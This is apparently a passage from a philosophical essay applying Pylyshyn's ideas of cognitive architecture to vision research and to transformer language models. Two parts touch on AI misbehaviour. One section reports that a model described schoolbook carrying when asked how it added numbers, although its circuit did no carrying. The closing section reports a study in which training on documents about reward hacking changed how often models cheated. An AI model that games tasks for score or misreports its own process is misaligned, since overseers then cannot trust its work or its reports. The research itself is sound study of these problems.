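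Pylyshyn also argued that vision follows principles that would be odd in reasoning. Gaetano Kanizsa drew a row of regular octagons with one partly hidden behind another shape. The sensible guess is that the hidden part completes another octagon, but people see a more complicated, lopsided figure, even with regular octagons on either side.

David Perrett and colleagues found something similar in single brain cells in monkeys. Some cells fired when an experimenter left the room, but not when he made similar movements that didn't take him towards the door. These cells fired equally whether his departure would disappoint the monkey or mean nothing to it, so they responded to a complex event but apparently not to what it meant to the animal.

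The Müller-Lyer illusion alone can't prove the general thesis, because the failure of one belief to change one percept doesn't show that no belief can change any percept, as Vetter, Badde and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating cognitive penetrability of perception across the senses*. They also report that some theorists count the illusion as a case of penetration. On this view, people who grow up among rectangular rooms learn how the edges of walls and floors relate to length, and they apply this to the drawing. But even if the illusion comes from such learning, measuring the lines with a ruler doesn't change it. What the viewer has learned about edges stays the same when her belief about these lines changes, so it doesn't behave like one of her beliefs.

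### Encapsulation and subdoxastic states

Pylyshyn acknowledged a large debt to Jerry Fodor's account of perception. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, began with reflexes, which he called "dumb" in that they involve no inference and are unaffected by what we believe. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you will blink even if you are certain he would never hurt you.

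Fodor thought perception was like a reflex only in the second way. The light reaching the eye doesn't contain enough information to settle what is out there, so the visual system has to add information and draw inferences. Psychologists had concluded from this that perception must draw on the perceiver's general knowledge. Fodor replied that inferences need premises, but these could come from a small store of information private to the visual system rather than from everything the person knows.

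This is what Fodor meant by calling a process informationally encapsulated. A simple spelling checker is similar. It does some work on each word, comparing it with its own list, but it can't access the computer's address book. It will therefore mark your surname as a mistake even if the address book contains it.

Pylyshyn sometimes used "encapsulated" and "impenetrable" interchangeably, but the ideas are worth separating. A process is impenetrable if new beliefs have no effect on it. Encapsulation would explain why they have no effect, because it means the mind is built so that the process has no access to those beliefs. Encapsulation comes in degrees. A process might have access to a few of our beliefs but not the rest, and it would then be penetrable by those few.

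In 1978 Stephen Stich described a third idea, *subdoxastic states*, which contribute to our beliefs without being beliefs themselves. For example, each eye has a slightly different view of a nearby cup, and the visual system uses the difference to work out how far away the cup is. The visual system must register the size of the difference, but the viewer is not aware of it and can't reason from it. Suppose she believes that she will win a prize if the difference is more than a tenth of a degree. Even if her visual system registers a difference that large, she won't conclude that she has won.

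Encapsulation limits the information that gets into a process, while a subdoxastic state is one that general reasoning can't use, and the two needn't occur together. When we hear a sentence, we are unaware of most of the steps by which we work out its grammar, so the states involved are subdoxastic. Our beliefs about the topic might still influence those steps, which would make the process penetrable.

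### Making a banana grey

The best-known evidence that knowledge reaches vision concerns colour. In *Memory modulates color appearance*, Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues (2006) showed 14 people photographs of fruit on a grey background and asked them to adjust the colours until the fruit looked grey. The controls changed the whole fruit's colour but kept its shading, so a banana could become pink, blue or properly grey and still look like a banana.

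People went past grey and made the banana slightly blue, the opposite of yellow. A grey banana apparently still looked a little yellow to them, so they added blue to cancel this out. They didn't make this error with plain discs or patches of random noise, which have no usual colour.

Hansen and colleagues expressed the size of the effect as

memory colour index = *a* / *t*,

where *t* is the distance between the neutral grey people chose for the control shapes and the colour they thought natural for the fruit, and *a* is how far they went past that grey in the opposite direction. If natural yellow were 100 units from grey and someone stopped 8 units into the blue, the index would be 8 per cent. The average was 8.23 per cent, with a range of 4 to 13 for different fruits. This is three to five times the smallest difference people can detect, and all 14 participants showed the effect.

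### Seeing or judging?

Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of this sort. In some of these, people judged hills to be steeper when they wore a heavy backpack, or a room to be darker after they remembered doing something unethical. Firestone and Scholl argued that none of these studies gave good evidence that thoughts or desires change what we see. Their claim was bolder than Pylyshyn's because it covered all of visual experience, not only early vision.

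Firestone and Scholl set aside several effects that don't bear on whether beliefs change what we see. Closing our eyes, for example, changes only the input to vision. Two beeps can make a single flash of light look like two, but this happens whether we like it or not, so one sense may be affecting another. The brain also has many nerve fibres running from "higher" regions back to the visual cortex, but Firestone and Scholl didn't think these settled the question, since most brain regions have several functions and we rarely know which one a given fibre serves.

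Most of their objections describe ways people's answers can change while their vision stays the same. For instance, people may guess what the experimenter hopes to find. When other researchers told people that the heavy backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles, wearing it no longer raised their estimates of the slope. Some effects also appear where they should cancel out. People who remembered a bad deed chose a darker patch than everyone else from a row of grey patches used to record the brightness of the room. If the memory had made everything look darker, it would have darkened the patches too, and they would have chosen the same patch as everyone else.

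Memory colour effects are harder to dismiss, because researchers had found them repeatedly with careful controls, and an object's usual colour is a sensible clue to use when the light is uncertain. In *Memory colours affect colour appearance*, Witzel, Olkkonen and Gegenfurtner (2016) replied that none of the objections applied to their work and offered a model of how memory and the signal from the eye could combine.

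Valenti and Firestone (2019) took up the challenge in *Finding the “odd one out”*. They noted that one estimate of the effect for bananas was as high as 22 per cent. If that were right, a grey banana should look about a fifth as colourful as a real one, but to most of us it just looks grey. They suggested that people trying hard to remove every trace of yellow might go slightly too far, without seeing anything unusual.

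To test this, they showed people a grey disc, a bluish disc and a bluish banana, and asked which was a different colour from the other two. The blue was the shade that people in earlier studies had chosen when they tried to make a banana grey. If that shade looked grey on a banana, the banana should have matched the grey disc, and people should have picked the bluish disc. Of the 148 people who answered consistently, 1.4 per cent picked the bluish disc and 68.9 per cent picked the grey disc. The rest picked the banana, perhaps because they couldn't see any difference in colour and chose the odd shape. In a second experiment, people also had to remember where the bananas had been, which ensured that they noticed them. This time, 2.5 per cent picked the bluish disc and 73.9 per cent picked the grey disc.

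This is strong evidence against an effect as large as the adjustments suggested. Even an effect half that size should have led people to choose the two discs about equally often. A much smaller effect might have gone unnoticed, though, because people did the test at home on their own screens and the colours differed only slightly.

### Dim light and the edge of vision

More recent studies have looked for the effect in conditions where people can't see colours well. In the model that vision scientists now favour, perceived colour is a weighted average of the signal from the eye and the object's usual colour. If the signal has variance σₛ² and the remembered colour has variance σₚ², the weight on memory is

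*w* = (1/σₚ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σₛ²).

Memory counts more when the signal is noisier. Suppose memory has a weight of 8 per cent when we look straight at a banana. If the signal from the corner of the eye has twice the variance, the weight rises to about 15 per cent.

Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani (2026), in *Enhanced memory colour in peripheral vision*, tested this by repeating the fruit experiment with 12 people. When the fruit was off to one side, people made it too blue, or too red for lettuce, as the model predicts. When they looked straight at it, the effect was around zero or negative. The study supports the idea that memory helps when vision is poor, but adds to the doubts about the original result.

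The effect of dim light seems to be much easier to notice. Cohen, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous*, showed people grey posters of familiar things. People said the posters looked coloured in very dim light but not in bright light. Young (2026), in *Does what you know affect what you see?*, describes the published version, in which 15 students looked at 16 pictures, including the Facebook logo and a stop sign. When the researchers covered most of each picture and told the students what it showed, the students saw no colour, even in dim light.

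Plikat, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *Memory color influences conscious object perception*, tried to reduce the role of judgement further. They showed, for example, a yellow banana to one eye and a blue banana to the other. People can't see both at once, so the two alternate without their choosing, and participants pressed keys to report which they saw. Across 24 people and 12 objects, the object's usual colour was more likely to appear first and was seen for longer overall. The reported averages imply that a colour was in view about 7 or 8 percentage points more of the time when it suited the object. Ten of the participants knew what the experiment was about, and could have been quicker to report the colour they expected. The experiment also tested which of two competing colours people see, not whether a grey banana looks yellow.

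Together, these studies make it fairly likely that experience with coloured objects affects what people see when the signal is weak or ambiguous. It is much less clear that *beliefs* do. Plikat and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment so far can separate knowing that bananas are yellow from an association the visual system has learned from seeing yellow bananas. The covered posters suggest an association, because the students had the knowledge and it made no difference without the familiar shape. Blurring a picture of a fruit also weakens the effect, even when people still know which fruit it is.

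None of these experiments follows Pylyshyn's procedure, which requires changing a belief while keeping the picture the same. We could tell people that the banana they will see in dim light is a wax model painted blue. If it then looked blue, or at least less yellow, that would be strong evidence of penetration. If it looked as yellow as ever, the effect would resemble the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists even after we learn that the lines are equal.

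Even an association would cause some trouble for Pylyshyn's account. He allowed early vision some memory of its own, but he placed object recognition after early vision. If the visual system has to recognise a banana before making it look yellow, then recognition affects perceived colour. A defender could count this kind of recognition as part of early vision, but the more processes early vision includes, the less the claim rules out. Vetter and colleagues make the same complaint about the debate in general. They conclude that many of the senses are penetrable, though not all, and they cite an experiment in which people smelled the same odour under the labels "parmesan cheese" and "vomit" and didn't recognise it as the same. But they count any change in experience that comes from the content of a belief or memory as penetration, whereas Pylyshyn also required the change to make sense given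 that content. By 2026 much of the disagreement concerned where vision ends and what counts as a belief, and better experiments alone may not settle it.

### Impenetrable but not primitive

Even if Pylyshyn was right that no belief alters early vision, it would still be a very complicated process. Computer programs that interpret line drawings give some idea of what might be involved. In a drawing of a box, each line could be an edge that juts out towards us, an edge that recedes like the corner of a room, or the outline of something in front of something else. Only certain combinations can meet at a corner. A program can start with every possibility for every line, discard those that don't fit at one corner, recheck the neighbouring corners, and repeat until nothing changes.

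Human vision may use a different method, but it has to solve similar problems. When a line drawing of a cube seems to flip, the apparent sizes and brightness of its faces change together, as if a new interpretation of one part had spread to the others. In the program, the amount of checking depends on the drawing, so by the rule about loops the whole process can't be a primitive operation. Its intermediate states also represent things, such as edges and the surfaces they belong to, yet beliefs don't affect the process.

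This matters because Pylyshyn wanted the functional architecture to be the level at which cognitive explanation stops. Early vision counts as part of the architecture if the test is whether beliefs can influence it, but as a cognitive process if the test is how many steps it involves. There are at least three ways to deal with this conflict.

We could treat all of early vision as one operation of the architecture. A theory of thinking would then start from the description of surfaces that early vision delivers, just as it starts from the signal that a transducer delivers. This would keep impenetrability as the mark of the architecture, but we would have to drop, at least for vision, the rule that a primitive operation contains no smaller representational steps. Strong equivalence would also become a much weaker requirement. Two systems could work out depth by entirely different methods and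 still count as having the same architecture if they produced the same descriptions in comparable times. Most vision scientists want to know which method people use, so a theory that ignored the difference would leave out most of what they study.

Alternatively, we could accept that some computation takes place below the cognitive level. Early vision would have its own symbols, procedures and simpler operations, and general reasoning would use only the results. Similarly, a Python program can use the sum of two long numbers without having access to the carrying, which the interpreter handles. This fits the way vision scientists already work, and Stich's subdoxastic states would belong at this lower level. But processing representations would no longer be enough to make something cognitive. Pylyshyn had assumed that the phenomena we can explain by representations and programs form a single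 natural class, and this option splits that class in two. We would need a reason for calling only one part cognition, and saying that beliefs can affect that part looks more like defining cognition than discovering something about it.

The remaining possibility is to give up impenetrability as the mark of the architecture. Early vision would then be a cognitive process that happens to be unaffected by most of what we know, and the architecture would consist of more basic operations, perhaps ones such as comparing the labels on two lines. All processing of representations would have the same kind of explanation, and strong equivalence would keep its original meaning. But psychologists would lose the more useful half of the test. They could still show that a process is not part of the architecture by finding a belief that changes it, but if they found no such belief, they would have to rely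 on reaction times and errors to decide whether it was.

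## What could count as the primitive operations of a trained network

To apply Pylyshyn's criteria to a neural network, we have to decide which of its operations are basic. Its designers can't simply tell us, because training forms groups of units that do recognisable work. Pylyshyn and Jerry Fodor set out a firm view of where networks belong decades before any network could hold a conversation.

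### The 1988 dispute

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) defines a cognitive architecture as the basic operations, resources and principles that work on an organism's representational states, and compares it to what a computer's user manual would describe. On this definition, showing that neurons form a network doesn't establish what the architecture is, because the neurons might be connected differently from the thoughts they support.

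Fodor and Pylyshyn's example was the VAX, a common computer of the time. Each time a VAX reads from its memory, electrical pulses pass through much of the machine, and its elements switch when their input crosses a threshold. This is also a fair description of a network, but most programs on a VAX still carry out one instruction after another. They concluded that networks could at best describe how the brain implements a symbolic architecture, in which case networks might constrain theories of thinking no more than biochemistry does.

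They argued that the same distinction applies to speed. The overall speed of a process depends on its implementation, while differences in speed between inputs are evidence about its algorithm, as with the two ways of sorting cards.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs. In the networks he discussed, a single unit stands for something much finer than a concept. One network that learned the past tenses of English verbs represented "go" as a pattern over many small features of sound, such as a rounded sound between a front sound and a back sound. A rule about verbs describes this network only approximately, and the exact description is the equation for how the units affect one another. Smolensky accepted that the network would merely implement a symbolic program if the program also described it exactly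 and completely. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, since we can check how well the rules fit.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agreed that networks are implementations but denied that this makes them irrelevant. One correct way to add two numbers is to keep moving 1 from the second to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 this way would take a million rounds, yet most people can do that sum in under a second. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, which leaves time for about a hundred steps in a row, too few for this method. Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that nobody knows which events in the brain count as steps. Chater and Oaksford replied that a limit ten or a hundred times higher would still rule out many algorithms.

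Their other example concerns inference. If a network stores animals as overlapping patterns and learns that chimpanzees like onions, it will also raise its estimate of how likely gorillas are to like them. This inference comes from the form in which the network stores what it has learned, not from a rule about apes, so a psychologist who ignored the implementation would miss the explanation.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, make a similar point with chess. We can play chess with coconuts, so the rules don't depend on the shape of the pieces. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row look alike, because they probably move alike.

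Michael Dawson and his colleagues were already working in this way in the 1990s. They trained a network on a task and then examined its hidden units, the ones between input and output, to find the rules it had learned. One network learned to classify short logical arguments, like the earlier one about whom John married, and to judge whether they were valid. When the researchers plotted a hidden unit's activation for every argument, the points fell into separate bands, and the arguments in a band shared definite features, such as the word "or". Some of the rules they derived from the bands resembled standard rules of logic, though nobody had programmed them in. The network used an unusual kind of unit that responds only to a narrow range of inputs, which made the bands easier to find and the network much easier to interpret than an ordinary one.

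### Four candidates in a transformer

Unlike with a brain, we know every number inside a transformer, but there are still at least four places where we could draw the line between the architecture and what runs on it.

| Candidate | When it became fixed | An example of what it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Machine arithmetic | When engineers designed the chip and chose the number format | Small differences between repeated runs |
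| Attention and feed-forward layers | When engineers chose the layout, before training | The cost of long contexts |
| Operations of a matching programming language | With the layout, though theorists described them later | Which skills extend to longer inputs |
| Circuits | During training | How a particular model adds |

Machine arithmetic is the lowest-level candidate. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the same request 1,000 times, with the model set always to pick the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The server grouped requests differently from one moment to the next, which changed the order of the additions. When the researchers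 kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

These differences resemble the wrong last digit on Pylyshyn's calculator, and only the arithmetic explains them. But the arithmetic explains very little else about the model, because weather forecasting programs use the same multiplications and additions. Engineers also often store a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, and its answers stay much the same. So the arithmetic looks like part of the implementation.

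### Attention and feed-forward layers

The designed operations are more specific. Each layer of a transformer has several attention *heads*, which work side by side. At every position *i* in the text, a head turns the current activations into three lists of numbers: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. Leaving out a constant, the proportion that position *i* draws from position *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σₛ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₛ),

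where the sum runs over all the positions available to *i*. The head then adds up the values in these proportions. If the products of query and key for three positions are 2, 0 and 0, the head takes about 79 per cent of its result from the first position and splits the rest equally. A feed-forward layer then transforms the activations at each position separately. Training decides what the queries, keys and values contain, but these formulas stay the same throughout.

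How the cost of these operations varies with the input is the question that complexity equivalence asks. A model with 80 layers uses all 80 for every token, whether the text is a nursery rhyme or a proof. In ordinary attention, each new token also needs a comparison with every token up to that point, so a head makes 500,500 comparisons over a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million over one of 10,000. (Some newer models limit how far back attention reaches, which slows this growth.)

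Attention therefore seems to contain a loop of the kind the flowchart rule excludes, although a chip can make the comparisons at the same time. Adding up the results in pairs then takes only about 10 rounds for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. So attention looks very nearly primitive if we count sequential steps, though far from it in total work. Pylyshyn's definition refers to "time or other resources", and here the result depends on which of the two we measure. Sternberg's memory experiment left open a similar choice between serial and parallel comparisons.

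For text of a fixed length, one pass through the network takes the same number of steps for 2 + 2 as for 36 + 59, so by the timing test alone the whole pass might be a single primitive operation. That would be the kind of oversized operator Newell and Simon warned about, so we need other evidence of the stages within a pass.

Written-out reasoning restores some of the variation, because a model can write more for a harder problem, which gives it something like a loop. If an 80-layer model writes 500 tokens of working before it answers, information can pass through as many as 40,000 layers in sequence. Chater and Oaksford's slow method of adding moves one unit at a time. If each move took at least one layer, 80 layers could never move a million units, but a model that wrote down each new pair of numbers could, given enough room.

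### What the fixed operations rule out

In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) starts from the designed operations and asks what must be true of a transformer whatever its weights are. If a transformer has no information about position and every position can draw on every other, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. "Cats eat fish and" and "fish eat cats and" would then get the same continuation. Real models avoid this by adding a code for position to each token. Klein compares the underlying format to a bag of Scrabble tiles, because the bag imposes no order and any order is part of what the tiles represent.

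In most language models, each position draws only on earlier ones, so adding words doesn't change what the model has already computed. For example, "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant". The model's activations at "fish" are the same in both sentences, whereas a person can go back and reinterpret the word after reading the rest.

Klein concludes that a transformer's working representations have "at most" the structure of a list, while human language needs something richer, such as a tree. Transformers would then be models of written text rather than of how people process language. He suggests that transformers calculate the states of a simpler step-by-step machine in parallel. For example, a machine that goes into state A whenever it reads a 0 and state B whenever it reads a 1 needs *n* steps for *n* digits, but we can get the whole sequence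 of states in one parallel step by replacing every 0 with an A and every 1 with a B.

The invariants are real and hold for every model with the relevant layout, as facts about an architecture should. The conclusion about lists is weaker. As Klein allows, later positions could hold information about the structure of everything so far, so the activations at "rod" might record that "fish" was a verb. He sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this, partly because he thinks each position is unaffected by the order of the tokens before it. That is true of a single layer but not of several. In "dog bites man and", the first layer can combine "man" with "dog" and "bites", whereas "dog" has nothing before it. In "man bites dog and", the roles of "man" and "dog" are reversed. A second layer can use this difference at "and", even without position codes.

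McGrath and Russin also cite studies that reconstructed sentences' grammatical trees from language models' internal states and found that these states seem to affect the models' grammar. Klein archived his paper as a draft he wasn't entirely happy with, though he stands by the general argument. The invariants show where a transformer can store structure, but they don't seem to show that it has none.

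### A programming language to match

Fodor and Pylyshyn's comparison with a user manual suggests looking for operations we could write programs with. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a language built from such operations. Its *select* operation compares positions in pairs and marks those that meet a condition, and *aggregate* averages the values at the marked positions. Together they correspond to attention. Other operations change the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does.

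For example, a RASP program can check whether brackets match. At each position, it selects everything up to that point and subtracts the proportion of closing brackets from the proportion of opening ones. The brackets match if the difference is never negative and ends at zero. For "())(" the values are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, so the program rejects the string even though it has two brackets of each kind. A version for two kinds of bracket, each checked separately, needs two layers and three heads. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer can't repeat a layer an arbitrary number of times.

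A program like this shows what a transformer *could* do. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) describes Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. It also reports that when Weiss and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way, the networks' attention matched the programs to varying degrees. The match was only partial for reversing a string. In one task where it was close, Weiss and colleagues had also trained the network to reproduce the program's attention pattern.

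*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles a language other than RASP into a transformer. This language is inspired by production systems, the sets of if–then rules that Newell and others used to model the human mind. A transformer can therefore support more than one virtual machine, and we need evidence from trained models to tell which, if any, a given model uses.

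The best evidence for RASP concerns *length generalisation*, in which a model trained on short inputs also succeeds on longer ones. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in a restricted version of RASP. A later version, C-RASP, counts symbols and compares the counts. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that it can express the same things, layer for layer, as transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

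They also tested a prediction about strings made of alternating blocks of *a* and *b*, such as *aabbba*, which has three blocks. According to the theory, a transformer with *k* layers and no position codes can recognise strings of *k* + 2 blocks but not *k* + 3. One-layer models scored 100 per cent on three blocks and 22 on four. Two-layer models scored 100 on four and 51 on five, and three-layer models scored 100 on five and 37 on six. Deep models fit the prediction less closely. Ten layers should have been enough for twelve blocks, but those models reached only 62 per cent, so training evidently doesn't always find a solution that the architecture allows.

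This is the sort of regularity that Pylyshyn attributed to an architecture, since the limit comes from the number of layers and no amount of training on the task removes it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that C-RASP predicts length generalisation much better than the standard classes of computer science. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) also describes C-RASP as the most predictive account known, but notes that no general method can compute the bounds that would guarantee success on longer inputs.

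Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked in the other direction, from trained networks to programs. They rewrote a small transformer as a program in a RASP-like language, which is possible if one simplifies how the network rescales its activations. The size of the full program grows exponentially with the size of the network. They then removed every part that made little difference and, where they could, replaced what remained with simple named operations. They counted the simplified program as faithful if it matched the network's predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

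Models that generalised to longer inputs, including the bracket counter, could often be converted into short, readable programs. Models that didn't generalise were hard to convert. This doesn't show that only the successful models have selection and aggregation as basic operations, because the unsuccessful ones have attention and feed-forward layers too, just as a badly written program uses the same instruction set as a good one. Whether a short program can describe what a model does depends on the program the model runs, not on the machine that runs it.

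### The induction head

A circuit performs a more specific job than any of these operations. The best understood is the *induction head*, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic described in 2021. It continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a story mentions someone called Marta Quill, and the name "Marta" appears again several pages later. If each name is a single token, the circuit works as follows:

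1. In an early layer, a head at each position takes nearly all its information from the position just before. The activations at "Quill" now record that "Marta" came before it.
2. When "Marta" appears again, a head in a later layer produces a query that matches keys meaning "preceded by Marta". It therefore draws mostly on the earlier "Quill".
3. The value it copies from there raises the probability that the next token is "Quill".

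The circuit needs at least two layers, because the second head uses what the first one wrote. It also works on random strings of tokens that have never appeared together, so it doesn't depend on what the model has learned about Marta. In effect, it applies the rule "if A was followed by B, then after A expect B" for almost any A and B. Huang and colleagues recovered from some of their small models a copying program that works this way.

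That looks like the symbolic rules that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked. Smolensky could point out that the rule is only approximate, since attention comes in degrees. In a 2022 follow-up, Anthropic's researchers found that some induction heads also matched similar words, such as a word and its translation. They also found that the heads appear within a short stretch early in training.

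Whether the induction head is a primitive operation depends on which criterion we use. It always runs the same number of steps in the same order, so the flowchart rule lets us treat them as one operation. But the record that "Marta" came before "Quill" is an intermediate representation, which Pylyshyn didn't allow inside a primitive operation. By that standard, the induction head is a very short program whose primitive operations are its attention steps.

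### How one model adds

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out intermediate steps. They looked for *features*, patterns of activation that stand for something identifiable, and for their effects on one another. They found two pathways working in parallel.

One pathway estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other pathway deals only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Later layers combine the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

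When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But no part of the circuit carries a 1. The model presumably learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, and learned to calculate them through a separate process. Its explanation seems to be a very clear case of invented stages like those that turn up when people think aloud.

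Timing wouldn't have exposed the false report, because both pathways run within a single pass, which uses the same number of layers with or without a carry. But Hu and Wang found that reasoning models wrote more when a sum involved carrying. A model may therefore have one method of adding within a single pass and another that it uses in the text it writes. To compare its algorithm with a person's, we have to say which method we mean.

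The last-digit pathway may also be a general resource that the model uses for more than one sort of question. The researchers found the same feature for adding 6 and 9 active when the model filled in a table of observation times and when it worked out a journal's year from its volume number, though neither text mentioned addition. However, they traced these effects in a simplified replacement that matches the original model imperfectly, and they said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

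### Do circuits stay the same?

A functional architecture should stay the same from one task to the next, and some circuits come fairly close to this. Jack Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks in a version of GPT-2, an early language model. In one, the model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and in the other it had to name the colour of an object from a list. About 78 per cent of the attention heads that mattered were the same in both tasks.

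But the same heads don't always run the same algorithm. Researchers had explained how the model completes the sentences about Mary and John by a circuit that suppresses the repeated name, which leaves Mary. In 2024, Jatin Nainani and colleagues changed the sentences so that both names were repeated. The algorithm should have failed, yet the model still did well, using all the original heads with some new connections between them. This is much more like a machine running a slightly different program than one with a single fixed operation for finding the right name.

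Alan Sun proposed in 2025 that we directly measure whether a model applies a consistent process across different inputs. He called a model's circuits stable if it does, and found in three case studies that stability helped predict how well models generalise. If he is right, stability comes in degrees and varies between skills. A model might have something close to a fixed operation for one kind of task and a collection of special cases for another.

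Researchers can also disagree about which algorithm a circuit carries out. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in several language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many units each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied some of the same models and described them as placing numbers on a spiral and adding by rotation. Both descriptions may be partly correct. But Maxime Méloux and colleagues, also in 2025, showed that even complete knowledge of a network may not settle which algorithm it uses. They trained networks small enough to check the possible circuits exhaustively, and found that many different circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit could fit several algorithms.

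This is close to John Anderson's argument about mental representations, except that here the evidence includes every weight and activation as well as behaviour. Pylyshyn answered Anderson by asking for more constraints, and some are available here. We can prefer the circuit that also explains the model's mistakes, or the one that still works on new kinds of input. We don't know whether such preferences would leave only one circuit in a large model.

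Circuits can also differ between networks trained on the same task. Small transformers that learn to add on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, usually place the numbers around a circle. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some add by rotating around this circle, while others average the positions of the two numbers and use the direction of the midpoint. Small changes in the settings or the random starting weights could decide which method a network learned. The two kinds of network are therefore weakly but not strongly equivalent.

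If a transformer's layers are its functional architecture, then trained transformers are much the same machine running different programs. If its circuits are its functional architecture, then two transformers can start with the same layout, learn from the same examples and end up with different architectures. Pylyshyn's view is partly compatible with the second description, because he allowed that practice might add to a person's architecture. But he was thinking of a mind that already had basic operations to practise with, whereas nearly everything that distinguishes one trained transformer from another comes from training.

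## Whether changing the weights changes the architecture or the beliefs

Training can turn two identical networks into quite different machines, so it matters how far a functional architecture can change and still count as a functional architecture. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn accepted that maturation, illness and perhaps long practice can change the architecture, but ruled out changes that follow from what a person has found out.

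Learning to type shows the difference between changing the architecture and changing beliefs. A beginner looks for each letter, but with enough practice she types "the" in what feels like one movement. She gets there through repetition, not by learning anything about the word. If we then swap two of the keys and tell her, she will believe us but keep pressing the old keys for some time unless she slows down and looks. Practice has built something that her new belief can't immediately alter, which is how a new primitive operation should behave.

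Practice can also change what people see. After a few thousand attempts, most people become much better at judging whether two short lines are exactly aligned. The improvement often disappears if the experimenter rotates the lines by 90 degrees. If people had learned a fact about lines, they could have applied it at any angle.

But some long training does teach a fact. Professionals who sort day-old chicks by sex traditionally needed months or years to become good at it. In 1987, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar wrote a short set of instructions on where to look on the chick and what shape to look for. Beginners who read them could sort photographs about as accurately as the professionals. So a slow change isn't necessarily a change in the architecture. We also have to ask whether telling the person something would have had the same effect.

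### The robot that replaces its own chips

Pylyshyn imagined a robot that can repair itself. When one of its chips is faulty, it pulls the chip out and fits a new one from a storage bin. Its program can therefore change its hardware, which looks like a case of beliefs altering the architecture. Pylyshyn's answer was to divide the process into stages:

1. The program works out from its symbols that a chip needs replacing. The symbols and the program explain this stage.
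2. Transducers turn the resulting symbols into signals for the robot's arm.
3. The arm swaps the chips, and mechanics explains how it moves.
4. The new chip changes the circuitry, and so changes what the robot can do.

The program alone can't explain the final result, because the result also depends on which chips were in which places. If someone had put the wrong kind of chip in the bin, the robot would have reached the same decision but ended up with a different architecture. The program influences the hardware indirectly, as the farmer influences his hens.

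### One step of gradient descent

Training a language model has stages too. People choose texts, usually because of what the texts say, and the network predicts each token. The training program then changes the weights. To see what this last stage depends on, take a single unit with two inputs and no constant:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

Let the weights be 0.5 and −1 and the inputs 2 and 1, so the output is 0. Suppose the correct output, *t*, is 1. With the loss *L* = ½(*y* − *t*)², the slope for each weight is the error times the input:

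∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ = (*y* − *t*)*x*ᵢ.

The error is −1, so the slopes are −2 and −1. With a step size η of 0.1, the weights become 0.7 and −0.9. The same inputs now give 0.5, which is halfway to the target, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125.

The calculation used only the inputs, the error and the step size. The update would have been the same whether those inputs came from a sentence about Canberra or a table of rainfall. Training a deep network requires passing the error back through many layers, but the update to each weight still comes from multiplying such numbers. The rule includes no test of whether a sentence is true or what follows from it, so it seems to belong with the robot's arm.

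The update also affects inputs that the unit wasn't trained on. For another pair of inputs, *z*₁ and *z*₂, the output changes by

−η(*y* − *t*)(*x*₁*z*₁ + *x*₂*z*₂).

For inputs of 1 and 3, the output rises from −2.5 to −2. For 1 and −2, the sum in the last bracket is zero, and the output stays at 2.5. The change spreads to inputs that overlap with the trained one, whether or not they are logically connected. But if earlier training has given things with similar meanings similar activations, this spreading will often look like inference. The network that learned that chimpanzees like onions, and then guessed that gorillas do too, worked in much this way.

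The update rule does not depend on what the training text means, but its effects may. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking. Whether the models cheated more or less often afterwards depended on the claims in the documents.

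There are at least three ways to understand a change like this.

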